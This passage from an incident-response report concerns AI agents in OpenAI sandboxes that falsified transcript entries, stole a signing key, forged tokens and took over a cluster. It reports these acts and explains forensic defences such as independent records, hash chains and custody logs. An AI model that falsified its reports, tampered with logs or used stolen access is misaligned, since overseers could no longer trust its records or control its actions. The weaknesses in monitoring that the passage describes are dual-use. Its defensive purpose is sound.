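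OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to contradict the team's finding. Both could be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it, because the team saw no agent succeed at that either. Both could also be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log from the transcripts it gave the team. OpenAI doesn't explain which it means. Readers could easily take its sentence to mean that the transcripts contain no false results, but at least 96 transcripts do.

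A third LessWrong post, *the agents used better integrity primitives*, plausibly argues that neither report can prove that the transcripts are complete and unaltered, or that every command they show is the one that ran. Its claim that the evidence has proved OpenAI's statement false is too strong, because it assumes that graders and monitors see the same transcripts the team received. The team thinks a grader would have used those transcripts, but calls this a guess.

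The team noticed the falsified entries partly because the same transcripts showed the agents' preparations, and the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. Companies that receive only a summary of the reasoning would have less evidence for detecting falsified entries. The team also warns that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no sign in a transcript.

### Keys and code that agents left behind

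Evidence left within agents' reach can help them attack again. The agents that reused Artifactory's signing key on July 19 found it in the service's cache, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging access tokens. Agents involved in the earlier attack had left all of it there.

OpenAI had handled earlier evidence better, preserving the compromised Artifactory's storage before rebuilding the service. According to Greenblatt, the rebuild erased the old message board from the live service. OpenAI still quoted a message from May 12 in its August report, so some record of the board survived.

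On July 20, OpenAI also preserved the agents' files from the stranger's storage account when it removed them from public view. The files held the Hugging Face logins that revealed the connection, so OpenAI might have discovered its own role much later if it had just deleted them.

OpenAI couldn't move the signing key out of reach in time because it didn't know agents had stolen it. Companies therefore need protection that works before anyone notices a theft. They can restrict each sandbox to reading its own files in shared storage, and move those files to an evidence store when the run ends.

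The evidence store should have its own network and logins. If OpenAI had kept evidence on the cluster that agents took over on July 19, the agents could have read or changed it.

### Records made outside the agent's control

*the agents used better integrity primitives* argues that ordinary logs aren't audit trails. It applies an old security standard that requires a monitor to be tamperproof, always in use, and small enough to verify. The example agent's transcript doesn't meet this standard, because the harness writes it inside the sandbox. The copy at the log collector is safer from later changes, but it can contain only what the harness sent.

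The company can compare the transcript with three records made elsewhere:

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy's copy of the model traffic | The actions the model requested and the results it received | Whether those results were true |
| Host's record of network traffic | Which machines the sandbox contacted, when, and how much it sent | Which program inside a virtual machine sent the data |
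| Recorder inside the virtual machine but outside the agent's container | Which programs ran and which files they opened | Reliable information after the agent takes over the virtual machine |

Suppose that, according to the transcript, the agent ran the billing software's tests at 14:03 and they all passed. The proxy's copy matches, so nobody has changed that entry since. But the recorder shows a program opening the customer file at 14:03, and the host's record shows an attempt to reach an outside address a second later. The entry is therefore incomplete or false, even though it is unaltered.

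Investigators should look for mismatches between the transcript and the recorder's log. A command that appears only in the transcript may never have run. A program that appears only in the recorder's log may have been started by a hidden command or a background script. Many mismatches will be harmless, because operating systems start programs of their own. Comparing the two records from an ordinary run beforehand shows which mismatches to expect.

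Investigators can compare records only if they can match events between them. METR's team received transcripts with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team had to reconstruct those times, and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. If an agent runs five commands a second and two clocks differ by two seconds, ten commands could match the same event. The company should synchronize its clocks and give each tool call an identifier that appears in as many records as possible.

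### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the text almost certainly changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, the log collector calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match.

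In a toy version, each log entry is the number of kilobytes the sandbox sent in one minute. The fingerprint starts at 100. For each new entry, the collector multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits. Someone later changes the 5,000 KB entry, the size of the customer file, to 50.

| Original entry | Original fingerprint | Altered entry | New fingerprint |
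|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 820 | 120 | 820 |
| 5,000 | 740 | 50 | 790 |
| 80 | 260 | 80 | 610 |

Investigators who saved the final fingerprint, 260, can see that the altered log gives 610. This toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing 5,000 to 0 would leave every fingerprint the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

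An intruder who controls the collector can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. To make such changes detectable, the collector can send its latest fingerprint and the number of entries every minute to a separate system that a different team controls. The intruder can then make undetected changes only to entries added since the last report.

A hash chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when the collector received it. If OpenAI had chained its transcripts, the 96 with falsified entries would have passed every hash check. The company therefore needs independent records to detect false entries, as well as hash chains to detect later changes.

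### Custody records

A custody record lists who collected a piece of evidence, how they did it, and everyone who has handled it since. With a fingerprint taken at collection, it lets a later reader check that the file is still the same. A record for the example sandbox's memory might look like this:

```
ITEM 17-03   memory image of sandbox-17

14:09 UTC   A. copies the memory from the host
            sandbox paused, network card detached
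            fingerprint saved in a separate system
14:31 UTC   A. moves the image to the evidence store
            fingerprint checked: matches
16:05 UTC   B. receives a working copy for analysis
            original stays in the store
```

If an AI model analyses the evidence, the record should also include the model's name, instructions and output, so that another investigator can repeat the analysis or trace an error to its source.

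Custody matters most when the organization under investigation supplies the evidence. OpenAI chose the search terms used to select the transcripts METR received, and stated that it had not redacted the transcripts. The first set, about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out that the data it had received was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the team already had. The team substantially revised its report as it received more data.

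Fingerprints taken when OpenAI first stored the transcripts would have let the team check that nobody had changed them since, but not whether OpenAI had handed over every relevant one. The team needed an independent record to compare the transcripts with to check for missing ones, and tracing messages from the board partly served this purpose.

### What each response preserves

The findings described here all came from logs, transcripts and stored files, not from copies of an agent's memory. That supports accepting the loss of memory when a company already has good records elsewhere. But a company whose harness keeps the conversation only in memory, as AutoGen did, would lose its best evidence.

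The table applies to the example agent, whose harness runs inside the sandbox. It assumes that a full cut includes killing the sandbox's processes. If responders only detach the network card, the memory survives but keeps changing.

| Evidence | Cut every connection | Cut only outside connections | Freeze first | Restrict and watch | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and running processes | Lost | Survive, but keep changing | Survive | Keep changing unless responders save a copy first | High, if the copy comes from a layer the agent doesn't control |
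| List of open connections | Lost, unless the host recorded it | Partly lost, unless the host recorded it | Survives in the saved memory | Changes, but the host can record it | High, if the host made the list |
| Disk | Survives, unless the platform deletes the sandbox | Survives, but programs can still alter it | Survives | Keeps changing unless responders save a copy first | Moderate, because the agent could have altered files earlier |
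| Transcript and tool-call records | Survive, with any unsent entries on the disk | Survive, and new entries reach the collector | Survive, with any unsent entries in the saved copy | Survive and grow | Moderate, until investigators compare them with outside records |
| Host, proxy and DNS logs | Survive | Survive and may grow | Survive | Survive and grow | High for destinations and times, lower for encrypted contents |
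| Model provider's records | Survive until the provider deletes them | Survive until the provider deletes them | Survive until the provider deletes them | Survive and grow | High for requests and answers, but they can't confirm what happened in the sandbox |
| Files the agent left on other systems | Survive until someone removes them | Survive until someone removes them | Survive until someone removes them | Survive, but the agent may change any it can still reach | Low, until investigators match them with other records |
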